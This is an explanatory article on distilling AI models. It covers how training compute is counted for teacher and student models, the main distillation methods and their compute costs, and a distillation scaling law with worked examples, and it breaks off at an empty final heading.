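# Distillation from frontier AI models: compute savings, compute estimates and catch-up times

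## Teacher, student and the counting of training compute

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) credits the technique with a large recent gain in how efficiently developers can refine some models.

Distillation also makes it harder to say how much compute it took to make a small model that learned from a large one. The total might include only the compute used to train the student. It might also include the compute the teacher used while the student trained, or even the compute used to build the teacher. For the same student, the largest of these totals can be hundreds of times the smallest.

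A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine which token it predicts next.

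Developers train models in stages. The first and longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Post-training is everything that follows, and it shapes the base model's skills and behaviour. One common form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

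The boundary between training stages is partly a matter of labels. The glossary in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) gives the example of a developer with three training stages who may choose to call the first two pre-training and the last fine-tuning.

Estimates of how much compute goes to each stage of training also differ, as they do for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts its post-training at about 5% of the total, based on 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning and 2.8 million of pre-training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put it at about 20% in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the lower one covers only reinforcement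 learning and the higher one comes from another analyst's estimate. Pre-training still uses most of the compute in both estimates, but counting only pre-training misses a larger share than it would have a few years ago.

### Counting operations: the 2N and 6ND rules

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the products. Processing one token, called a forward pass, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token. The usual convention counts 2N FLOP whether the model is reading the token or writing it.

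Learning costs more. After the forward pass, the training software compares the model's prediction with the target and works backwards through the network, layer by layer. For each layer it needs two results: how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which tells it how to update them, and how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it must know before it can move to the layer below. Each result takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generation model, derives the total in this way: 2N forward and 4N backward, or 6N per token. Over D tokens of training,

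C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an early statement of the rule, and it remains the standard shortcut. N here means active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's blocks, and the blocks it skips cost nothing.

The shortcut omits part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. That part grows with the length of the text. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, it increases the 2N by a fraction equal to the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model. A model of width 4,096 reading texts of 8,192 tokens would need about a sixth more compute than the rule predicts.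 The rule is more accurate for wider models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues compared the rule's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. The rule is less accurate for small models with long texts, so *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), which reports a large set of experiments at Apple, replaces 2N with a corrected formula.

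The compute count for reinforcement learning has more terms, because the model must generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds the compute for generating the attempts, running forward passes of a reference model (a second model whose probabilities serve as a comparison), and updating the model being trained. If the two models are the same size and every generated token is used in one update, the total is roughly 2N + 2N + 6N, or 10N, per token.

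### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research organisation's guide to its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

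The guide includes a worked example for iGPT-L, a version of ImageGPT, the image model OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days of work (one V100 chip running for 2,500 days, or 2,500 chips for one day). A V100 performs at most 125 trillion FLOP per second at the number format Epoch AI assumed, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Multiplying these figures by an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

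The two methods give similar results where developers have disclosed enough to apply both. Erben and colleagues compared 23 such pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because outsiders using the hardware method usually have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware method for regulators, since it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. For distilled models, however, a developer's own chip records don't include the teacher's computation if it ran on another company's chips, as happens whenever the developer uses the teacher through an API, an interface for using a model over the internet.

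### The account of a distilled model

Applying the two rules to a teacher and a student gives three amounts of compute to count. N_S and N_T are the numbers of active parameters in the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number of tokens the teacher trained on.

- The student's updates cost 6·N_S·D_S, as in any training.
- The teacher's forward passes cost 2·N_T·D_S when the teacher scores every token the student sees. The teacher is no longer learning, so there is no backward pass to pay for.
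- The teacher's own training cost 6·N_T·D_T.

Busbridge and colleagues use this account but replace 2N with their corrected formula. They give each of the teacher's entries a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much of it they count.

An invented example shows how much the total depends on the weights. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 20 billion active parameters, previously trained on 2 trillion tokens, scores each of the student's tokens. The student's updates take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the teacher's scoring takes 4 × 10²¹, and the teacher's training took 2.4 × 10²³. Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four situations, and each gives this student a different total.

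| Situation | Entries counted | Total FLOP | Multiple of the student's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher exists and its scores cost nothing extra | Student's updates | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| The teacher exists, but the developer must run it | Updates and scoring | 4.6 × 10²¹ | about 8 |
| The developer must train a teacher, and stores its scores for reuse across many students | Updates and teacher's training | 2.41 × 10²³ | about 401 |
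| The developer must train a teacher and run it for one student | All three | 2.45 × 10²³ | about 408 |

Epoch AI gives its most confident estimates an error range of about a factor of 3 in either direction, and its most speculative estimates about a factor of 31. In this example, the choice of what to count changes the total by more than both factors.

The teacher's scoring takes nearly seven times as much compute as the student's updates. The ratio is N_T divided by 3·N_S, so scoring takes more compute than learning when the teacher has over three times the student's active parameters. The teacher uses less compute if it writes training text instead of scoring all of it, because it then uses 2·N_T FLOP only for each token it writes, and the student can train on the same text several times without further teacher compute.

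Published counts of distillation compute often include the teacher's forward passes but not its training. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, trained small models to identify which person, place or thing a name in a text refers to. Their formula counts 6N for the student's updates, 2N for the frozen teacher, and another 2N for any text the student writes during training. By this count, training one student with 4 billion parameters took 1.27 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That figure excludes the teacher's training and the student's earlier pre-training. Both omissions are reasonable in a study that compares training methods on the same starting models, but they mean the figure understates the compute needed to create such a model from scratch.

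### Own compute, compute behind, and compute to match

A model's *own training compute* is the FLOP spent on updating its parameters, including those of the base model from which it started. Suppose a student starts as a base model pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and then trains once on 1 billion tokens of the teacher's writing. That last step uses 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a thousandth of the pre-training compute, so counting it alone would understate the student's own training compute about a thousandfold. Epoch AI avoids this error by including base models in its totals. Other published figures differ in which stages they cover. In the comparison chart of *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small distilled model, that model's figure includes pre-training, distillation and supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and the stages included for the other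 models vary.

The *compute behind a model* is its own training compute plus a share of its teacher's, set by a stated rule. No rule is obviously right. Counting all of the teacher's training toward one student makes sense if the developer built the teacher for that purpose. If the teacher trains ten students, a tenth each seems fairer, and in the original example that reduces the compute behind the student from 2.45 × 10²³ to 2.9 × 10²². If the teacher also serves millions of paying users, the student's fair share might be close to nothing. A teacher may have had a teacher of its own, so the rule must also say where the chain stops. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the forward passes of a frozen teacher. They doubt that anyone can trace how the compute used to train a helper model affects the quality of the data it produces, so they see no sound basis for dividing that compute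 among the models that benefit. This is a good argument against false precision, but the teacher's training is still relevant because the student could not have learned from the teacher without it.

The *compute a rival would need* to match the model is a forecast, not a record of past spending. A rival that can use the same teacher needs about as much compute as the student's developer did. If it reaches the teacher through an API, the teacher's scoring or writing runs on someone else's chips, and the rival pays for it in dollars. A rival with no teacher has to reach the same ability by ordinary training. That may take far more compute than the student's own training, but it could take less than all the compute behind the student, because the rival doesn't have to build a large teacher first. Better training methods also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a rival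 that starts later may need less. But a rival may also need compute for many failed experiments of its own, which the usual definitions of training compute exclude.

### Why developers distil, and why outsiders count

Much of the motive for distillation is to reduce the compute needed to run a model after training. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token whenever it answers, and Busbridge and colleagues note that the total over its lifetime is typically much larger than the compute used for pre-training. Smaller models use less, but making one good ordinarily means training it on far more text than its size would otherwise justify, often many trillions of tokens, which is slow and expensive. Distillation may reach the same quality with less training. It can also speed up development, because a company with one strong model can pass some of that model's skills to a family of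 smaller ones without repeating the whole process for each.

Developers seldom report training compute, so outsiders estimate it. It is one of the few facts about a model that they can estimate without the developer's help. Across many models, more training compute has gone with better performance and higher cost. Erben and colleagues add that developers can calculate the figure before training starts and third parties can check it, which is why some laws use it as a trigger for extra duties. Analysts also use it to judge who can afford to build a model of a given ability. These uses assume that a model's ability reflects the training compute recorded for that model, but a distilled student owes part of its ability to compute recorded for its teacher.

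## Ways to train one model on another

People use "distillation" in two senses, both of which Nathan Lambert describes in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. In the everyday sense, distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. The everyday sense covers several methods, which differ in what the student receives from the teacher. That determines what access a developer needs and how much compute the teacher uses.

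### Matching probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer the accuracy of a large model, or of several models averaged together, to a single model that needs little enough compute to serve many users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a small model could learn from a large group of models. The 2015 paper explains that this works because the relative probabilities a large model gives to wrong answers hold information about how it generalises. For example, a classifier that recognises a photograph of a BMW also gives small probabilities to "garbage truck" and "carrot", and the label "BMW" doesn't show that the first is many times higher than the second.

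A language model is also a classifier, with tokens as its classes. For example, a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of three tokens might be given the unfinished sentence "She drank a cup of".

| | tea | coffee | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Student A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Suppose the training text continues with "tea". Ordinary training gives each student a loss of −ln(0.70), or 0.36, because it looks only at the probability of the token that appeared. Student B would write "gravel" a quarter of the time, but its loss is the same as student A's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions instead:

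KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v, and the result is zero only when P and Q are identical. With the teacher as P and the student as Q, the result is 0.03 for student A and 0.48 for student B.

The corrections also differ. Training on the word "tea" lowers the probability of both other tokens, so student B becomes even less likely to write "coffee". Training on the teacher's distribution raises the probability of "coffee", lowers that of "gravel" and leaves "tea" unchanged. A student could eventually learn the same thing from text the teacher wrote, since about 29% of the teacher's completions would be "coffee". But it would need many completions of the same sentence, while the full distribution provides that information in a single example.

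A well-trained teacher often gives nearly all its probability to one token, and then the ratios among the others hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits z by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 into roughly 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07, so "gravel" and "coffee" now count for more. Teacher and student both use the raised temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. If the correct answers are known, the loss can combine both sources:

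L = w × τ² × H(teacher, student) + (1 − w) × H(correct answer, student)

H is the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on its first argument, so minimising one minimises the other. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker corrections at higher temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by weighting the correct answers much less than the teacher's probabilities.

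In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after learning from labels alone and 74 after it also matched a large network's probabilities. The large network made 67. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the 146-error network had no protection against overfitting. A second test provides stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training pictures, so its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities the teacher gave that digit when shown other digits. After they corrected the student's tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

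Scoring a text in this way takes 2·N_T FLOP per token. The developer needs the teacher's logits, and normally the two models must also share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, so that their probabilities refer to the same list. Storing the probabilities is also difficult, because a billion tokens of text produce 100 trillion of them with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Some developers keep only the few most likely tokens at each position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from DeepSeek, describes how the company instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which is far smaller, and rebuilds the logits from it when training the student.

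### Training on the teacher's text

Matching the teacher's probabilities over whole answers, and not just token by token, would mean adding up every answer it could possibly write. In 2016 Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush, who worked on machine translation, replaced that impossible sum with one likely output. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) sets out their procedure in three steps: train a large teacher, let it translate the source sentences, and train the student on pairs of source sentence and translation. The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning,

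L = −Σ ln p_S(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, y_t is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p_S is the student's probability for it. Only the author of the text has changed. If the developer samples many answers from the teacher, this loss leads towards the same goal as matching probabilities, with much more noise along the way.

The developer needs only the teacher's text, and the two models can have different tokenizers. The same text can be used to train any number of students.

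The teacher's answers can include its reasoning traces, so that the student trains on the steps as well as the result. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Traces make the teacher's text much longer. By Lambert's approximate figures, Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 2023 held 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, or about 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset of 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens, or over 8,000 per prompt. At 2·N_T FLOP per token, a teacher with 32 billion parameters would need about 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate those 10 billion tokens.

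Companies that sell access to closed models have stopped returning full traces, according to Lambert, and developers have turned more to teachers with published weights, which anyone can run to get the whole trace. Developers may not lose much by switching. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the most capable model is often not the best teacher, that the teams behind the leading open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

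### On-policy distillation

A student that trains only on its teacher's text learns to continue only from good partial answers. When it writes for itself, it makes mistakes that the teacher wouldn't make, and it has to continue from a partial answer unlike anything in its training. Because it hasn't learned how to recover, it becomes more likely to make another mistake, which moves its answer even further from the text it trained on.

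*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) restates a bound from imitation learning research on how errors accumulate. If a learner goes wrong at a rate ε while following the expert's path, its total error over L steps of its own path can grow as fast as ε × L². An answer ten times as long could then accumulate up to a hundred times as much error. If the expert also advises on the states the learner reaches by itself, the worst case grows only in proportion to L, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Lambert treats these results as an analogy for language models, because their losses compare probabilities and don't count right and wrong moves.

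On-policy distillation applies the idea by letting the student write. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, gives the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single forward pass and returns the probability it would have given to each token.
3. The training software scores each token as ln p_T − ln p_S, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
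4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In the three-token example, student B gets −3.2 when it writes "gravel", +1.8 when it writes "coffee" and 0 when it writes "tea". Averaging these scores over what the student would write and reversing the sign gives KL(student‖teacher), which is 0.72 here and is called the reverse KL because the student now comes first. It penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, whereas the forward version, KL(teacher‖student), weights each mismatch by the teacher's probability and so penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher might write.

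The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher fully. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL in this case because forward KL leads a small student to spread probability over text the teacher would almost never produce, while reverse KL concentrates it on the teacher's main choices. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the better direction depends on the task and that reverse KL makes the student's answers less varied. Their own on-policy loss used forward KL, as did the one in *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work. "On-policy" therefore means that the student writes the training text, whichever loss is used.

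In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher's scores were worst on the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it was predictable from everything before it.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's scores depend on what the student has written so far, so a bad start can make them less reliable. Song and Zheng report a study of mathematical reasoning in which a teacher continued students' partial solutions less accurately as the solutions grew longer. The simple version of on-policy training also can't teach the student to use a token it never produces, because only the tokens it writes get a score. Developers therefore usually train on the teacher's text first and use on-policy distillation afterwards.

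The student uses 8·N_S FLOP per token to write and learn, and the teacher uses 2·N_T to score, so the two models use equal compute when the teacher is four times the student's size. Thinking Machines counted nearly equal compute for a teacher of 32 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, at 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the teacher and 8.2 × 10¹⁹ for the student. (The company used an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which did slightly better, but counted the larger one for comparison.) The student keeps changing, so the teacher has to score new text in every round, and a developer can't buy the scores once and store them.

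It is still unclear how much information about each token the student needs from the teacher. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because scores for single sampled tokens are noisy and often make training unstable. The three-token example has the same problem, since student B writes "tea" seven times in ten and learns nothing from it. But *Motif 3* (2026), another model report, describes training that uses only the teacher's log-probability for the token the student wrote. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses only the sign of the difference between the two models' probabilities for that token, +1 if the teacher's is higher and −1 if it is lower, with comparable or better results.

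Even a sign requires the teacher's probability for a token that the student chose. An outside developer can get that only if the interface gives probabilities for text that customers submit. The direct form of the method also needs a shared tokenizer. Lambert thinks this is partly why the method thrives inside companies' own model families. Song and Zheng describe substitutes that need only text. One trains a separate judge on the teacher's answers and uses it to score the student's. Another compares answers from both models to write grading criteria for each prompt. Both still respond to what the student writes, but they lose most of the detail because they score whole answers.

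### Several specialists, one student

In 2026 many developers used on-policy distillation to merge models of the same size. Reinforcement learning in one subject tends to erode skills in another, so developers train a separate specialist for each subject and then combine them. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash, its 309-billion-parameter model. First, supervised fine-tuning produces a common starting model. Next, reinforcement learning turns copies of it into specialists in mathematics, coding, tool use and other subjects. Finally, the starting model becomes the student. It answers prompts from every subject, and the specialist for each prompt scores the answer token by token. The loss is the reverse KL between the student and that specialist.

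DeepSeek-V4 merges more than ten specialists in this way, replacing its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the adopters. The teachers are usually as large as the student, as Hugging Face observes, and they are useful because they are specialised. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes one exception, a document-reading model with 0.8 billion parameters that learned from 4-billion-parameter teachers.

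Adding teachers doesn't add scoring compute, because only one teacher scores each answer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its twelve teachers, which have 250 billion parameters each. If the teachers are the same size as the student, the total is 10N FLOP per token, the same as for reinforcement learning with a reference model. Ma and colleagues report that scoring adds almost no running time, since the teachers score finished answers while the student writes others, but scoring still uses the same number of FLOP. The developer must also train each specialist teacher, which took 150,000 to 175,000 written answers per subject in Ma and colleagues' smaller experiment.

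Here the student gains nothing from a larger model's pre-training. Its teachers started from the same base model and contribute only what they learned in further post-training. The phrase "trained by distillation" in a 2026 model report therefore does not imply that the model learned from a larger one.

A stronger outside model may be a worse teacher. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist, built on a model with 30 billion parameters, with the more capable Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 45.4% to 51.5% with its own specialist but only to 45.6% with the outside model. When the loss compared the 64 most likely tokens at each position, training with the outside model collapsed and the score fell below 1%. At the start of training, the student diverged from the outside model about five times as much as from its own specialist.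 The experiment tested only one substitution and left every other setting unchanged, so tuning might have improved this result. Large teachers can work in on-policy training, as they did when Alibaba's Qwen3 team trained its small models. The teacher's similarity to the student seems to matter as well as its strength, and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) proposes checking similarity in advance by counting how many of the most likely next tokens the two models share.

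It is not settled whether merging has to be on-policy. In tests by Ma and colleagues, their own method closed 94% of the gap between the starting model and the specialists, while plain fine-tuning on the specialists' text closed 82%. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on fixed text did just as well, and directly combining the specialists' weights recovered most of the gain.

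### Co-distillation

In co-distillation, the teacher model is still training while the student trains on its outputs. The loss is the same as for matching probabilities, except that the teacher's distribution changes from one step to the next. Meta used the method for its Llama 4 models.

Training the student alongside the teacher can avoid nearly all the compute needed to score text with the teacher. The teacher already runs a forward pass over every token it trains on, so a student reading the same text can use the probabilities from that pass. This saves the 2·N_T FLOP per token that separate scoring would take. Text that only the student reads still needs separate scoring, and the student's early targets come from a partly trained teacher. Only the developer training the teacher can use this method, and it has to count the teacher's training compute unless it would have trained the teacher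 anyway.

Some post-training methods approximate this by training the models in turn. Song and Zheng mention work that alternates reinforcement learning with transfer between models that are both still changing. Ma and colleagues tried a second round in which they trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the merged student, then used them to teach it again. The share of the original gap that the student had closed rose from 94% to 99%.

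### Cases at the edge of the definition

**Web text that contains model outputs.** A base model that reads a chatbot's answers on a web page learns from them with the same loss used for training on a teacher's text. It is more useful to call this distillation only if the developer chose or commissioned the outputs in order to train on them. Otherwise any model pre-trained on a recent crawl of the web would be a student of many unknown teachers, and the term would no longer distinguish one model from another. Stray web text therefore doesn't count, though it may still improve the model. A developer that deliberately collects pages full of a rival's answers does distil, but its intentions are hard to check from outside.

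**A stronger model may be used only as a grader.** In reinforcement learning, it can grade each of the student's answers with a single verdict. This counts as distillation if the term includes learning from grades, but very little information passes from one model to the other. A verdict of right or wrong holds at most one bit, however long the answer is. For a sum with a known result, a simple program could replace the grader and the student would learn the same thing, so the grader's greater ability adds nothing. But for an essay, the grader's judgement shapes what the student learns to write, so the case for calling it a teacher is much stronger. Lambert doubts that developers gain much from using the strongest models as graders, which he considers too expensive and messy.

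**A model trained on its own filtered answers.** A model writes many attempts, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them. The loss is the same as in training on a teacher's text, but there is no second model, and the new information comes from the filter. This counts as distillation only if another model does the filtering and so acts as a grader. Self-distillation is a borderline case. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model to match, without a hint in the prompt, the probabilities it gave with the hint. The loss is distillation in the narrowest sense, but no larger model contributes anything. The compute behind such a model is only what was used on the model itself, including to write and score its training text.

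The table sorts the methods by what an outside developer could use.

| Method | Access needed | Teacher's compute | Usable through a paid interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | Logits; normally a shared tokenizer | 2·N_T per token scored; reusable if stored | Only if it returns token probabilities |
| Training on the teacher's text | Text | 2·N_T per token written; reusable | Yes, but reasoning traces only if it shows them |
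| On-policy distillation | Teacher's probability for each token the student writes; normally a shared tokenizer | 2·N_T per token, repeated as the student changes | Only if it scores submitted text; text-only substitutes exist |
| Merging specialists | The specialists themselves | 2·N_T per token, however many teachers, plus the training of each | No; the developer trains its own teachers |
| Co-distillation | The teacher's training run | Close to nothing beyond the teacher's own training, for shared text | No |
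| Grading whole answers | Verdicts | 2·N_T per token read or written | Yes |

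## When distillation needs less compute than ordinary training

Distillation saves compute only if it produces a better student than ordinary training would with the same compute. Developers report conflicting results. Distillation produced better small models than ordinary pre-training in the Gemma, Minitron and Apple model families, but a team working on models for phones found that it produced worse ones. Busbridge and colleagues, who list these results, ran hundreds of controlled experiments to find out when each outcome occurs. They found that it depends on the student's size, the amount of text it trains on, the teacher's quality and, most of all, whether the teacher already exists.

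### The experiments

The students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, and trained on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens. Students trained on a separate part of the data from their teachers, all of it from the English part of C4, a public collection of web pages. Each student learned only to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, not to predict the actual next token. Raising the temperature didn't help, unlike in Hinton and colleagues' early work.

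The measure of quality is the ordinary training loss, which is −ln p averaged over text that neither model has seen, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.42 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 9%.

In one set of experiments, six teachers each taught students of many sizes at several levels of compute. The teachers had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute in ordinary training. In another set, the researchers kept the students fixed and varied the teachers, trading size against training text. Teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, whether large models with little training or small ones with a lot. A formula for the student's loss can therefore describe the teacher by its loss alone.

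### The distillation scaling law

The law builds on a formula for ordinary training:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L is the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens. For a student with N_S parameters that trains on D_S tokens from a teacher with loss L_T, the formula becomes

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
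|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text | 1.220 |
| A, α | How much a shortage of parameters adds, and how fast that shrinks as the model grows | 3,355; 0.408 |
| B, β | The same for a shortage of text | 18,186; 0.431 |
| γ | Converts the two shortages into loss | 0.452 |
| A′, α′, B′, β′, γ′ | The same roles when the student copies a teacher | 2,243; 0.321; 24,181; 0.637; 0.764 |
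| L̃_S | Loss the student would reach by ordinary training on D_S tokens, from the first formula | calculated |
| c₀ | How fast copying gets harder as the teacher improves | 2.549 |
| d₁ | The ratio of L_T to L̃_S around which the bracket changes behaviour | 1.315 |
| f₁, c₁ | How abrupt and how strong that change is | 0.090; 522.6 |

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying, and the penalty is a product of three factors. The first grows as the teacher gets better. The second ranges from nearly 1, when the teacher is much better than the student could become alone, to nearly 0, when the teacher is much worse, because a strong student can copy a weak teacher almost perfectly. The third shrinks as the student gets more parameters and more training text.

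Busbridge and colleagues fitted the second formula to 697 training runs, and its predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses. But the formula as published can't describe a student that beats its teacher, because the penalty can't be negative. In the experiments, some larger students did beat smaller teachers, although with enough text the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

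With the paper's numbers, the two formulas can predict the loss of a 546-million-parameter student distilled from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher. Each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or 10.9 billion tokens for the student and 36.4 billion for the teacher. The first formula gives a loss of 2.25 for the teacher and 2.52 for the student if it trains in the ordinary way. In the second formula, the three factors of the penalty are 0.126, 0.52 and 2.62, which multiply to 0.17. The distilled student should therefore reach 2.25 + 0.17 = 2.42. The researchers measured 2.42 in a test with a teacher and student of these sizes.

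To reach the same loss by ordinary training, the student would need 25.6 billion tokens, or 2.3 times as many.

### Existing teachers and new ones

A saving in tokens is not yet a saving in compute, because the teacher computes too. The paper's compute formula is the three-entry account from earlier, with a switch δ on each of the teacher's two entries and F(N), the corrected count for one forward pass, in place of 2N:

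C ≈ 3·F(N_S)·D_S + F(N_T) × (δ_score·D_S + δ_train·3·D_T)

Each δ is 1 if that entry counts and 0 if it doesn't. For these small models, F is noticeably more than 2N. For the student in the example, F is 1.42 billion FLOP per token and 2N is 1.09 billion.

The table shows the results of applying the formula to the example, along with Busbridge and colleagues' general findings when they chose the best teacher for each student and budget.

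| Entries counted | FLOP to reach 2.42 | Relative to ordinary training | General result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1 | |
| Student's updates only | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.43 | Distillation wins up to a compute level that grows with student size |
| Updates and scoring | 9.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.86 | The same |
| Updates and teacher's training | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.7 | Ordinary training wins, or ties at very large budgets |
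| All three | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.2 | Ordinary training wins, or ties at very large budgets |

A 1% error in the law's prediction for ordinary training could eliminate the second saving. With an error of that size, the student might need between 20 billion and 34 billion tokens to reach 2.42, and at the lower end ordinary training would take less compute than distillation with scoring. In the last two rows, such an error would not be enough to make distillation take less compute than ordinary training.

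A developer that only has to run an existing teacher can improve on this example. The best choice of teacher is a small model trained on a very large amount of text, because it gives good probabilities and takes little compute to run. By the paper's calculation, a student of 500 million parameters could then reach a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and one of 10 billion could reach 2.2 with about half. The paper's text attaches these figures to the case that includes the teacher's training, but that contradicts the finding in the previous paragraph, so they almost certainly belong to the case of an existing teacher.

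The advantage runs out because distillation doesn't change what the student can represent. With unlimited text, ordinary training would bring the 546-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.18. A good teacher helps the student approach that minimum faster but can't lower it. A teacher with a loss of 2.25 eventually limits the student, which is learning to copy a model worse than it could have become through ordinary training. In the long run, distillation matches ordinary training only if the teacher is perfectly chosen. Larger students need more text to approach their minimum loss, so distillation keeps its advantage up to larger budgets for them. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that it may be best to start with distillation and switch to ordinary training later, but they didn't test this.

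Ordinary training is the better choice when the developer must train a teacher for a single student. The researchers say this is to be expected. Otherwise, the best way to fit a model to a body of text would be to fit a different model first and then copy it. The preprint's abstract says that in this case "supervised learning should be done instead"; the slightly softer wording in the 2025 conference version is "generally preferable".

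### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

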